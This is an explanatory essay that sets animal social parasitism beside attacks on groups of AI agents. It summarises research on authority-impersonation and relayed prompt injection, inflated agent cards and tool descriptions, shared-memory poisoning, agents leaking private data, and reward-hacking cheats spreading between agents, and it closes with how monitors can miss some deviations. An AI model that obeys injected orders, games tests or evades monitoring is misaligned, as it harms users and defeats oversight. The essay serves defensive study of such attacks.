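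In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested claims of authority on teams of four agents working in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. In impersonation, one of the benchmark's six types of attack, a sentence added to the user's request falsely says that someone in authority asked for or approved a harmful action. Ten language models each faced 50 such requests in each arrangement of the team. In Swarm, a decentralized arrangement in which each agent decides which one takes over next, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 52% to 94%.

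Kavathekar and colleagues attribute this success largely to agents putting perceived authorities first. That is plausible, but TAMAS lacks a control that the ant experiments had. Barbero and colleagues played worker sounds as well as queen sounds, so they could tell how much of the ants' reaction was due to rank. None of the six attacks in TAMAS makes the same harmful request without the claim of authority. The agents might have obeyed many of these requests without it, since they rarely refused even openly malicious ones. One agent deleted all quiz records even after remarking that the order to do so might be malicious.

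The benchmark does allow a rough comparison with direct prompt injection, in which the attacker adds a plain order to drop the original task and do something harmful. Averaged over the ten models, claimed authority did better in Swarm (82% to 68%). The two were almost level when the agents took fixed turns (80% and 79%), and the plain order did slightly better under a central coordinator (82% to 78%). These gaps are hard to interpret because the harmful actions differed between the two attacks, but they don't suggest that authority has a large effect in every arrangement.

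The false claim in TAMAS also arrives with the user's request, so it does not show that one agent can gain power over its peers by claiming rank. TAMAS did test a hostile agent that used only persuasive language on the others, and it failed in every field, model and arrangement. All these results come from models released by early 2025, and stronger models may respond differently.

An instruction from another agent can succeed without any supporting argument. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to a computer's command line and tested whether 18 language models would install malicious software. Seventeen models (94.4%) could be made to comply when the instruction came directly from a user, and 15 (83.3%) when it was hidden in a document that the agent looked up. All 18 complied when one agent read the hidden instruction and passed it to a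 second. The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The percentages are less striking than they look, because nearly all the models also obeyed when the instruction did not come from another agent. Only one model refused the user but accepted the same instruction from an agent, and three refused the document but accepted the agent. The result shows that models can accept instructions from a peer that they otherwise refuse, but three or four models are too few to measure the effect of trust between agents. The second agent also received all its work through the first, so it had little reason to find the request unusual.

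Some articles on agent security say that 82.4% of models fall for this kind of attack. The number probably comes from an earlier version of the same study, which covered 17 models, so it would correspond to 14 of them. The version with 18 models replaces it with 100%. The 82% in TAMAS is unrelated because it is a share of attacks, not models.

The agent that passes on the instruction in this experiment is a real member of the group and has the right to give the second agent work. It relays an outsider's text, which therefore arrives with a colleague's authority. Insects offer no close parallel, because a caterpillar has to make the queen's sound itself and cannot get a worker to do it.

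### A single chick that sounds like a brood

A common cuckoo chick throws the host's eggs or young out of the nest and then begs alone. Reed warblers bring it about as much food as they would bring to four chicks of their own, and it grows much larger than they are. The chick's begging calls mimic those of a whole brood, which helps it get this much food (Davies, Kilner and Noble 1998, *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*).

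Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick more than its size alone would explain. When the researchers put a single blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size in a reed warbler nest, the parents fed it less than they would a cuckoo. The cuckoo calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a small speaker beside a blackbird chick whenever it begged, the parents fed it as often as they fed cuckoos.

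*Signals of need in parent–offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) explains why the cuckoo chick needs to call so much. Reed warblers judge how hungry their brood is from both the total area of open mouths they see and the rate of calling they hear. As a cuckoo chick grows, its single mouth, though large, shows less colour than four warbler mouths would. The chick makes up for this weaker visual signal by calling faster.

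The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick instead simulates extra mouths. It has a patch of bare yellow skin under each wing, the same colour as the inside of its mouth, and it raises and shakes a wing while it begs. Foster parents sometimes try to put food into a patch. When Tanaka and Ueda dyed the patches dark, the parents brought less food (*Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo nestlings simulate multiple gapes for begging*, 2005). This is stronger evidence than a playback experiment gives, because the researchers removed the signal from a real parasite.

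Biologists often describe such displays as exaggerated, or "supernormal", stimuli, which have more of some feature than the natural object they resemble and so draw a stronger response. The standard example is a bird that leaves its own egg to sit on a much larger model egg. Receivers can be exploited this way when they follow a rule such as "more calling, more food" and have never needed an upper limit, because real chicks only call up to a certain level.

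The cuckoo fits the description only in part. It calls more than a single chick normally would, but no more than a whole brood, and the parents bring it the amount of food they would normally bring to a brood of four. The *M. alcon* caterpillars also fit only in part, because they were louder than the queens they resembled, but workers did not react to them more strongly than to a queen. Both parasites get a normal response that is meant for others, either a whole brood or a queen.

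### Exaggerated need and exaggerated skill

People falsely claim urgency to get AI agents to comply, much as a parasitic chick uses its begging calls to get food. Ash, the agent in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, gave e-mail records to a man who claimed to be in a hurry, but it might have done so without that claim. Testing this would require sending the same request with and without the claim of urgency, and few published experiments have done this between agents.

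The evidence is better for agents and tools that exaggerate their abilities. These claims affect who gets work rather than food, so the comparison with begging is loose, but in both cases the receiver gives more to whoever displays most.

In *Agent In the Middle* (2025), Neaves, of the security company Trustwave, gave a hostile agent using the Agent2Agent protocol a card that greatly overstated its abilities. The language model that chose among the available agents then sent the tasks to the hostile agent. This was a single demonstration on a test system, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

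Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They studied tools, the programs an agent can call on to do a job, which a model also chooses by reading a prose description. They changed only the descriptions. The models GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with a suitably edited description more than ten times as often as a competing tool with the original description. This is closer to a true exaggerated stimulus than the cuckoo is, because the wording drew far more use than an equally good tool received. However, the study tested tools rather than partner agents, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. An agent that chooses partners by their past results would presumably depend less on the wording.

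An agent that wins a task by overstating its skill may give itself away by delivering poor work. But if the attacker only wanted to see the task, detection comes too late, because the agent has already read any confidential material that came with it.

### Workers that kill their own queen

Newly mated queens of some *Lasius* ants take over the colony of another species. The invading queen must get rid of the resident queen, and in at least two species she gets the resident's own workers to do it. Two ant keepers, Taku Shimada and Yuji Tanaka, observed this in captive colonies and described it with the biologist Keizo Takasuka in *Current Biology* in November 2025.

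Shimada kept a *Lasius orientalis* queen overnight with a few *Lasius flavus* workers so that she would pick up their odour, then introduced her to their colony. Tomma (2025) reports in *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother* that the workers let her in and some fed her. Some hours later, the intruder found the resident queen and sprayed her with abdominal fluid. The workers began to attack their mother, and they attacked more violently the more often the intruder sprayed.

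Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* reports 16 sprays in 20 hours, while Tomma counts 15, possibly leaving out the first. The resident queen died after four days. Tanaka watched the other species, *Lasius umbratus*, whose queen seized a worker and rubbed it over her body to acquire the odour. This queen sprayed a *Lasius japonicus* queen only twice, and the workers killed the *L. japonicus* queen within half a day.

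These numbers come from individual takeovers in home-built nests, so they do not show that one species is generally faster. The behaviour is probably not an accident of captivity, however. In the interview *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (Myrmecological News Blog, 2026), Takasuka explains that the two species became parasites independently, so the behaviour seems to have evolved twice. About 20 years earlier, Shimada had also seen workers kill their queen after a *L. umbratus* queen moved in. In *Lasius reginae*, a relative of *L. umbratus*, the parasitic queen herself throttles the host queen.

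The fluid is probably formic acid, an irritant that some ants use in defence, but nobody has confirmed this. Takasuka told Science News that tests with synthetic formic acid could show whether it is enough to provoke the workers or whether another chemical plays a part. It is also unclear what the workers respond to. According to Tomma, the fluid changes the queen's odour so that her workers take her for a stranger, in which case the intruder would be corrupting a genuine identity signal. If the fluid is a defensive chemical, it might instead act as an alarm, and the intruder would be placing a false danger signal on the queen's body.

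Once the queen was dead, the *L. flavus* workers accepted the intruder. She began laying after about ten days, and a year later all of the colony's roughly 3,000 workers were her offspring. However, Christine Johnson, a behavioural ecologist who was not involved, points out that workers may accept a new queen without adopting her young.

Some kidnapper ants spread alarm through a whole colony. Regnier and Wilson (1971), in *Chemical Communication and "Propaganda" in Slave-Maker Ants*, studied *Formica* ants that raid other nests for pupae. The raiders spray the defenders with acetates from a greatly enlarged gland. The spray attracts more raiders and makes the defenders panic and scatter. These "propaganda substances", as Regnier and Wilson called them, evaporate more slowly than ordinary alarm odours, so the confusion lasts longer than a normal alarm would. This may be the clearest case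 of exaggeration among the animal signals described here, because the defenders' response does them no good.

### False accusations against honest agents

Attackers can turn defences that remove suspects against innocent members. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner by repeatedly entering the wrong password. A group of AI agents that expels or ignores suspicious members has the same weakness. An attacker can falsely report an honest agent for misconduct, or send it text that makes its next messages look like those of a hijacked agent. The second method is closer to that of the *Lasius* queen, who changes how her victim smells so that the workers misjudge it.

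In both cases the attacker also depends on the group's vigilance. A colony whose workers never attacked strangers would be safe from the *Lasius* trick but exposed to most other threats. Likewise, an accusation does most damage in a group that acts on it quickly and without checking. The attacker may benefit even if the group doesn't trust its agent very much. If three agents can do a kind of job and the group expels one, the other two get more of the work, and one of them may be the accuser.

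There is little direct evidence on false accusations between agents. None of the six attacks in TAMAS is a false accusation. In the closest one, two agents contradict each other to derail a task. Ash's defamatory message shows that an agent can pass on an accusation without checking it, but the target was a human, and no group of agents had to decide whether to act on it.

The closest experiment is O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023), a game in which language models play characters locked in a house, one of whom secretly kills the others. After each murder, the survivors discuss what happened and vote to banish one player. The killers often denied the crime and accused someone else, which measurably changed the votes. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it argued better and not because it moved around the house differently.

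This shows that language models can produce false accusations and that other models sometimes believe them, but not how often an accusation would succeed among agents doing ordinary work. Players in the game know that one of them is a killer, so they have to suspect somebody, whereas a working group can ask for proof or do nothing. On the other hand, each player has only one identity, while an accuser in an open group could mount a Sybil attack, posing as several independent witnesses who report the same thing.

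## Steering a group through shared trails and shared memory

A false order or begging call works only on those who receive it, but honest members of a group may follow a false trail and strengthen it themselves. Because ants leave their trails on the ground and AI agents leave text on shared boards, in files and in stored memories, an impostor can influence members it never meets.

### How a small bias grows

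Stigmergy works as a feedback loop, because the ants that a trail attracts also add to it. A simple rule gives the strength of a trail from one round to the next:

trail(t+1) = (1 − e) × trail(t) + deposits

Here *e* is the fraction that evaporates in each round.

Suppose two equally good paths lead to food. In each round, half the pheromone evaporates, and ten ants each choose a path and deposit one unit on it. By chance, path A starts with 11 units and path B with 9. If the ants choose in proportion to the square of each trail's strength, about six of the ten take path A in the first round. After three rounds, A has 13.2 units and B has 6.8. After seven rounds, A has 18.5 and B has 1.5.

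The bias grows because the ants respond more than proportionally to the stronger trail. If they divided in proportion to trail strength, the expected split would stay at 11 to 9.

An impostor who added three units to path B at the start would give it the lead, and the honest ants would then build it up. Evaporation would soon remove those three units, but by then the honest ants would be maintaining the trail. An impostor who waited seven rounds would need 17 units just to bring path B level with the other path.

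Evaporation is useful even without an attacker because it keeps algorithms modelled on ants from settling too early on a poor path (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025, *LLM-Powered Swarms*).

Aswale and colleagues measured the damage false trails could do in their simulated colony of 1,024 ants. The attackers laid food pheromone that the other ants could not tell from the real thing. It built up around the nest, and ants leaving to look for food struggled to get past it. When the false pheromone never evaporated, four attackers were enough to cut the food collected per honest ant to 5% of normal. This was an extreme case, since real pheromone evaporates and the simulated ants could not learn to distrust a trail that led nowhere.

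### Robots that smelled like cockroaches

*Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (Halloy, Sempo and colleagues, 2007) describes using artificial impostors to steer real insects. American cockroaches like to rest together in the dark. The researchers put small robots among them, covered in filter paper that carried cockroach hydrocarbons at the same concentration as a live insect. The robots were about the size of a cockroach but shaped differently. Cockroaches stayed in contact with a scented robot for 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds for another cockroach and 2.5 seconds for an unscented robot.

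Cockroaches choose a shelter through a feedback loop much like the one that builds a trail. They come across shelters at random but stay longer in one that has other cockroaches in it. Under a light shelter, a lone cockroach stayed for about 15 seconds on average, while each member of a group of six stayed for more than five minutes. A shelter that has a few early occupants therefore tends to keep them and gain more.

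The researchers gave groups of 16 cockroaches a choice between a dark shelter and a lighter one. When the groups settled on one shelter, they chose the lighter one 27% of the time. When the researchers replaced four of the cockroaches with robots programmed to prefer the lighter shelter, the groups chose it 61% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 30 trials of each kind, and some ended without a clear choice.

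In the other 39% of choices, the cockroaches drew the robots into the dark shelter. The robots followed the same social rule as the insects and stayed longer where others were present. An impostor that behaves like a member to fit in may therefore end up following the group it is meant to lead.

The robots worked mainly through their presence rather than through traces they left. The researchers replaced the floor paper before each trial, which removed the traces of earlier groups. However, *Conflictual influence of humidity during shelter selection of the American cockroach* notes that hydrocarbons deposited at a resting place can also attract cockroaches, so traces left during a trial may have added to the robots' effect.

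### Thirty agents among 300 simulated ants

*Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a simulation in which 30 agents influenced 300 simulated ants through pheromone alone. The aim was benign. The agents were meant to get the ants to form thin, connected trails in conditions where they would otherwise wander at random or gather in clumps. The agents learned how to move by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for actions that bring about a desired result.

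The researchers scored each run on how thin and connected the trails were and how many ants were on them. Scores closer to zero are better, and in runs without the agents, trails appeared at scores of about −1.6 or higher. The 300 ants alone averaged −5.99. Adding 30 ants that moved normally but deposited as much pheromone as the trained agents raised the average to −3.63. Adding the 30 trained agents instead raised it to −1.43, just above the level at which trails had appeared without them.

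Where the agents moved therefore mattered, but the amount of pheromone they laid may have mattered too. Each trained agent laid 100 times as much per step as an ordinary ant, so the 30 agents together laid ten times as much as all 300 ants. Extra pheromone was not enough by itself, but the comparison does not show whether skilful movement would have worked without it.

Of ten separately trained policies (learned rules for choosing moves), seven worked well, two failed occasionally and one produced no trails. Even good policies had trouble with ants that sensed pheromone poorly and moved erratically. In another test, of policies trained on one type of ant, 15 agents were enough to produce trails, ten came close to the threshold on average, and five were too few.

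This result is probably less useful to an attacker than it looks. The simulation had no food source, and the agents' task was to make trails form, not to make them lead anywhere in particular. The researchers did not test whether agents could divert a colony to a chosen place.

### Shared boards

Language models can imitate ants step by step, but slowly. Rahman and colleagues used one to simulate a small flock, and the simulation took about 300 times as long as an ordinary program. AI agents more often coordinate by writing text where others can read it, as on the blackboards described earlier. A note can attract followers as a trail does, but it can also contain an instruction, a lie or a secret.

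*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on agents that used shared boards to schedule meetings. Ten agents, each with its own preferences, tried to find times that suited the whole group. All of them used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken.

Two attacks succeeded every time. In one, an agent asked a second agent for private information that a third had shared with it, and the second agent revealed it despite instructions not to. In the other, the attacker sent the agents more text than the model could take in, and the system returned an error. Agents could only add messages to the boards in this test, so old text never disappeared as a trail does.

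Attempts to mislead the group did much less harm. The agents scored 81.8 out of 100 for the quality of their schedules without an attack, 81.7 with a hostile agent among them, and 79.1 after an outsider altered messages three times. Both drops are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 5 to 10 points. The loss of 0.1 points fits Nakamura and colleagues' description of the effect as relatively weak, but doesn't support their claim that one hostile agent can "misalign the entire system".

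One possible reason is that each agent kept its own preferences and used the board only to coordinate them. An agent could then weigh a false message against what it already knew, whereas the simulated ants had little information about where food was apart from the trails.

### Poisoned memories

Many agents keep a memory across sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memories, describes a two-step cycle. Before a session, the agent retrieves entries related to the new request. Afterwards, the system updates the memory with a record of what happened. If a retrieved entry affects the agent's work, the new record may repeat that entry, much as ants reinforce a trail they follow. Whether entries fade over time, as a trail does when its pheromone evaporates, depends on the memory's design.

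An attacker can use this cycle without direct access to the memory. The agent reads a web page, document or message that contains false information or a hidden instruction, and stores it in the session's record. In a later session, the agent may retrieve the entry and act on it, even if nothing else it reads in that session is hostile. The delay makes the source of this kind of prompt injection harder to trace.

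When several people's agents use one memory store, one person's entries can also influence the answers that everyone else gets (*SMSR*, 2026). *SMSR* cites an earlier attack, MINJA, that got false entries into shared memories about 98% of the time. That figure covers only the insertion of entries, which do no harm until an agent retrieves them and acts on them.

Researchers disagree about how realistic such attacks are. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that MINJA needs access to the victim's agent, which normally requires the user's login details. It also criticizes a web-page attack that worked only after the agent had stored the same text hundreds of times, which removing duplicates from memory would prevent. The first objection is strong for a private assistant but much weaker for a group with a common memory, where an impostor who gains admission can write to that memory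 as a member.

According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents do better on long tasks when they store and retrieve a lot of memories, but this also gives attackers more chances to insert a malicious entry and have an agent read it. The study found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

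The best evidence that one entry can change a whole group's behaviour comes from a study of cheating, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, and instructed them not to use special tricks to pass the tests and to report any problem they could not solve. Agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each entry.

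In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment with the same model, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. A trail normally needs repeated deposits to have this much influence.

Rejected cheats still showed other agents how to pass the test, and many of those agents cheated too. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

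Cheating also spread without any mark of acceptance. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These experiments did not test impostors. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, but the cheater did not pretend to be anyone else, and no agent had to check an identity. Agents copied a cheat only somewhat more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84 cases) than when the record presented the same cheat as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). This suggests that an impostor could do more harm by getting one bad entry accepted than by perfecting its disguise.

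Two facts limit how far these results generalize. The cheat was the only way to pass the faulty test, whereas in ordinary work a bad entry would compete with honest solutions that succeed. Most of the experiments also used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating can spread through shared memory without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, so other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

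In some other incidents from 2026, agents exchanged tricks on an improvised message board, but it is less clear how strongly cheating spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Letting old entries expire

The simplest defence is to let shared information fade. This works well against an attacker who writes once and leaves, provided honest members have not already taken up the false entry. It does little against one who keeps writing. Under the trail rule, a trail with steady deposits settles at a strength of deposits ÷ *e*, so doubling the evaporation rate *e* halves both the false trail and the honest one.

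In the simulation by Aswale and colleagues, attackers needed to be a significant share of the colony to do any damage when false pheromone evaporated more than about five times as fast as real pheromone. A defender could arrange this only by telling the two apart, which the ants could not do, so the result does not show that making all pheromone evaporate faster would help.

Expiry also creates extra work for honest agents, who must keep renewing information that is still true. A shared file may contain both a price that will be wrong tomorrow and a safety rule that should last for years, so a single expiry date cannot suit the whole file.

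### Recording where an entry came from

A shared file can record the author and source of every entry, whereas a pheromone trail does not identify the ants that laid it. Agents can use these provenance labels to give less weight to text from an unknown website. If the group later discovers an impostor, it can also find and remove everything the impostor wrote.

Labels require storage and checking, and they are hard to maintain when a memory system merges entries from several sources into one summary. Rating the summary only as reliable as its worst source would mean discarding much good information. Impostors can also forge labels unless the system protects them, for example with digital signatures.

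An entry with a genuine label can still be false, because an honest agent may store false information it read elsewhere. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) cites a study in which provenance checks alone failed as a detector of poisoned memories.

Agents may also ignore labels. In one of Vaid's experiments, 80% of the agents copied the cheat even when a heading marked the record as for information only, compared with 86% without the heading. Hiding rejected entries from agents may be safer, though Vaid did not test this. Agents would then no longer be able to learn from one another's mistakes.

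### Limiting each writer's influence

A group can also limit how much any one member adds. If each trained agent in the simulation by Pitteri and colleagues had laid only as much pheromone as an ordinary ant, the 30 agents would have supplied about 9% of the total instead of 91%. The agents might still have steered the ants by moving cleverly, but the researchers did not test this.

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits with expiry in a system of language-model agents that leave short traces for their neighbours. A new trace must match evidence that its writer holds. Other agents can pass the trace on but cannot strengthen it, and each relay shortens the time until it expires. These rules weaken the reinforcement that makes false trails dangerous.

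Agents could still cooperate usefully under these rules. On tasks that required 64 agents to combine scattered information, the system succeeded 58% of the time, compared with about 15% for simpler methods. But these tests measured coordination among honest agents, not resistance to impostors. An attacker could also lie about its evidence unless something other than its own agent checks that evidence.

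Limits on quantity help less when an attack needs only one entry, as in Vaid's experiments. An attacker can also get around a per-member limit with a Sybil attack, in which each false identity writes only the permitted amount. The limit also restricts an honest agent that has discovered a real danger and needs the whole group to act quickly.

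## When to reject a suspected impostor

Any defence strict enough to stop impostors will sometimes stop honest members too. Birds that host cuckoos face the same problem. A reed warbler that throws out a cuckoo's egg saves the rest of her clutch, but she may break one of her own eggs or throw it out by mistake. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, put model cuckoo eggs into nests at Wicken Fen in England in several years between 1985 and 2012. In 18 of 39 ejections, the warblers also removed or damaged at least one egg of their own. Warblers may have fewer accidents with real cuckoo eggs, because they can puncture those but not the resin models.

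A warbler that hatches a cuckoo loses her whole brood, which is much worse than losing one egg. But most nests contain no cuckoo egg. A bird that throws out every slightly odd egg often harms her own brood, and where cuckoos are rare she seldom gains anything. A host can therefore do best by accepting some parasites.

### The acceptance threshold

In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve published a general model of such decisions, which he and colleagues review in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez et al., 2020). In the model, an animal compares whatever it meets with a template and perceives some degree of mismatch. Impostors usually show more mismatch than members, but the two groups overlap. The animal accepts anything with a mismatch below a certain level, called the acceptance threshold, and rejects anything above it.

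A lower threshold is stricter, and the best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind and how harmful each mistake is. Reeve worked out six versions of the model for different situations. For example, a guard at a nest entrance has to judge whoever arrives, while a female looking for one mate can reject a male and keep searching.

*How to detect a cuckoo egg* (Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem, 1999) applies signal detection theory, which engineers first developed to pick out information in noisy communications, to egg rejection. In the theory's terms, a host can reject a cuckoo's egg (a detection) or accept it (a miss), and she can reject her own egg (a false alarm) or accept it. The paper first models a female whose behaviour already suits the appearance of the eggs, and then covers learning.

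The decision rule follows from comparing the expected cost of accepting with that of rejecting. Let *p* be the share of impostors among those the receiver judges, and let *x* be the mismatch it perceives. The likelihood ratio *L* shows how much more often impostors produce that mismatch than members do:

L(x) = P(x | impostor) / P(x | member)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that this particular egg or visitor is an impostor are

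P(impostor | x) / P(member | x) = [p / (1 − p)] × L(x)

Accepting an impostor costs *A*, and rejecting a member costs *R*. Rejection is the better choice when P(impostor | x) × A is greater than P(member | x) × R. Rearranging gives the rule:

reject when L(x) > [(1 − p) / p] × [R / A]

Parasitism rates at Wicken Fen show how much *p* matters. Cuckoos parasitized 24% of reed warbler nests there in 1985 and 1% in 2012. Suppose that a parasitized nest holds one cuckoo egg and three warbler eggs, and that other nests hold four warbler eggs. Cuckoo eggs then made up 6% of all eggs in 1985 and 0.25% in 2012. A warbler loses three eggs if she keeps a cuckoo's egg and one if she throws out one of her own, so R/A is 1/3. By the rule, she should have rejected an egg in 1985 if its appearance was more than about 5 times as likely for a cuckoo's egg as for one of hers. In 2012, the threshold was about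 133 times.

How many cuckoo eggs she then accepts depends on how good the mimicry is. Suppose that mismatch scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for her own eggs and on 2 for cuckoo eggs. The likelihood ratio is then L(x) = exp(2x − 2), and the best threshold rises from 1.8 in 1985 to 3.4 in 2012. At the 1985 threshold she rejects 57% of cuckoo eggs and 3.4% of her own. At the 2012 threshold she rejects only 7% of cuckoo eggs and almost none of her own, although she can still tell the eggs apart as well as she could in 1985.

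### Hosts that become stricter or more lenient

The real warblers changed in the direction the rule predicts. They rejected 31 of 42 poorly matching model eggs (74%) in 1985–86, 32 of 126 (25%) in 1997 and 11 of 59 (19%) in 2012. The abstract of Thorogood and Davies's study gives lower figures for the start and end of the period, 61% and 11%, but these also show a clear decline.

An experiment in 1985–86 supports the idea that individual birds adjust their thresholds, although such a slow decline could instead be due to evolution. Warblers rejected 1 of 25 closely matching eggs under normal conditions, but 9 of 23 after seeing a model cuckoo at the nest. In 1997 and 2012 the model made no detectable difference. This fits the rule if the risk was by then so low that one sighting didn't raise it enough to make the birds reject more eggs, though the later samples were also small.

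A suspicious egg can have the same effect as a sighting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, tested grey bushchats, which lay blue eggs, in southwestern China. The birds rejected 14 of 15 white eggs but only 1 of 18 blue model eggs. However, 6 of 11 birds given a blue model egg after rejecting a white one rejected the blue egg too. The white egg was evidence that another bird had laid in the nest, but it gave the hosts no other information about the blue egg.

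The comparison is imperfect because birds in the last group saw the blue egg later in incubation and so had more time to learn what their own eggs looked like. But Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020) report in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* that great reed warblers behaved similarly in an earlier experiment.

Learning could also explain some differences between birds of different ages. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that great reed warblers breeding for the first time rarely reject foreign eggs, while older birds reject them more often. A bird that has not yet learned how much her own eggs vary has good reason to be lenient. However, older birds may also reject more eggs because they have seen more cuckoos.

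Honeybee guards can change how readily they accept outsiders in much less time than a breeding season. When nectar is scarce, colonies rob each other's honey, and persistent robbing can kill a weak colony. Downs and Ratnieks (2000), in *Adaptive shifts in honey bee (Apis mellifera L.) guarding behavior*, watched guards as a period of scarcity ended. At first the guards accepted 80% of nestmates and 25% of bees from other colonies. Once nectar was abundant and robbing had declined, they accepted every bee.

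The colonies may instead have come to smell more alike, which Downs, Ratnieks and colleagues call odour convergence, and this could explain that change without any shift in the guards' threshold. In *En garde*, Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues (2008) produced a change too quick for odour convergence to explain. They put sugar syrup at the entrance of one hive, which sent its foragers out to search the area and rob five neighbouring hives. Fifteen minutes later they began testing the neighbours' guards again. Acceptance of nestmates fell from 74% to 52%, and of strangers from 59% to 30%. There were slightly more guards than before, but the first guard to meet each bee had also become stricter.

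The guards treated strangers from the robbing hive no differently from strangers from a quiet one, so they seem to have responded to a higher risk rather than learned the robbers' odour. It is unclear what makes them stricter. A follow-up study, *Alarm pheromones do not mediate rapid shifts*, found that alarm odours, an obvious candidate, are not the cause.

When the guard bees became stricter, they kept out 29 more of every 100 strangers but also turned away 22 more of every 100 nestmates. If half of all arrivals are robbers, this change is worthwhile if admitting a robber does at least three-quarters as much harm as turning away a nestmate. If only a tenth are robbers, admitting one must do about seven times as much harm. The researchers had caught and chilled the test bees and set them down with forceps, so guards may well reject fewer nestmates that fly home normally.

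Most published tests favour Reeve's model. Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited it, of which 45 used it to make a prediction. About 80% of the results agreed with the prediction, 9% disagreed and the rest agreed in part. These results support the general idea well, but over three-quarters of those papers concerned the simplest guarding situation, and journals may be less likely to publish failures.

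One of the failures involves paper wasps that live with the parasitic wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis*. These hosts meet more strangers, so Reeve's model predicts that they should be stricter. Instead, they accepted more strangers and also rejected more nestmates. Shifting the threshold cannot increase both errors, because a stricter guard should accept fewer strangers and a more lenient one should reject fewer nestmates. The parasite may be interfering with the hosts' ability to recognize nestmates, a possibility the model leaves out.

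### Recognizing an egg and keeping it anyway

A host may notice a foreign egg and still keep it. Ruiz-Raya and Soler review studies in which researchers filmed birds at their nests. Some birds pecked or touched foreign eggs and then incubated them. They rarely pecked or touched their own eggs, so they had apparently noticed the difference. A large or heavy egg is harder to remove, and some parasites destroy the clutches of hosts that reject their eggs. The rule above assumes that a correct rejection has no downside, so following it would lead to too many rejections in these cases.

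Uncertainty alone may be enough reason for a host to keep a suspect egg. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* reports that the warblers rejected most poorly matching eggs but accepted every egg from another nest of their own species, even before they had laid any eggs to compare it with. The study suggests that a bird unsure whether an egg is hers may keep it because throwing out her own would be the worse mistake.

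For the same reason, a group of AI agents that rarely rejects messages may still be able to detect impostors. Its monitoring may flag suspicious messages that the operator has decided not to block.

### How birds measure a mismatch

A threshold also depends on how the receiver measures differences. Dixit, Apostol and colleagues (2022) studied the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird that hosts the cuckoo finch, in *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law*. Under Weber's law, receivers notice relative differences rather than absolute ones, so one extra spot is easier to see on an egg with three spots than on an egg with thirty.

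The researchers replaced one egg in each nest with a similar-looking egg from another prinia. In the 119 nests they analysed, the birds rejected 19 of the replacements. The researchers scored the complexity of every egg's pattern, combining features such as the number of markings and the variation in their position. They then compared ways of measuring the difference between the new egg's score *a* and the clutch's average score *b*:

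difference = |a − b| / bᵐ

*m* should be 0 if birds judge absolute differences and 1 if they judge relative differences. The best fit was 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 1.88. Relative difference explained 14% of the variation in rejection, compared with 9% for absolute difference.

Complexity therefore has only a modest effect, and the researchers had tuned their score to predict rejection in these same nests. An untuned test on older data confirmed that differences in complexity predict rejection, but only the 119 nests provide evidence for relative judgement. Prinias rely more on colour and simple markings when eggs differ in those.

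Some hosts also respond to the direction of a difference. In experiments that Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe, several thrushes and other hosts rejected eggs browner than their own more readily than eggs that were equally different but bluer. A parasite's egg can therefore match poorly and still be accepted if it is too blue. Software that reduces every difference to one score would lose this information about direction. An attacker who knows which deviations a monitoring program ignores can exploit them.

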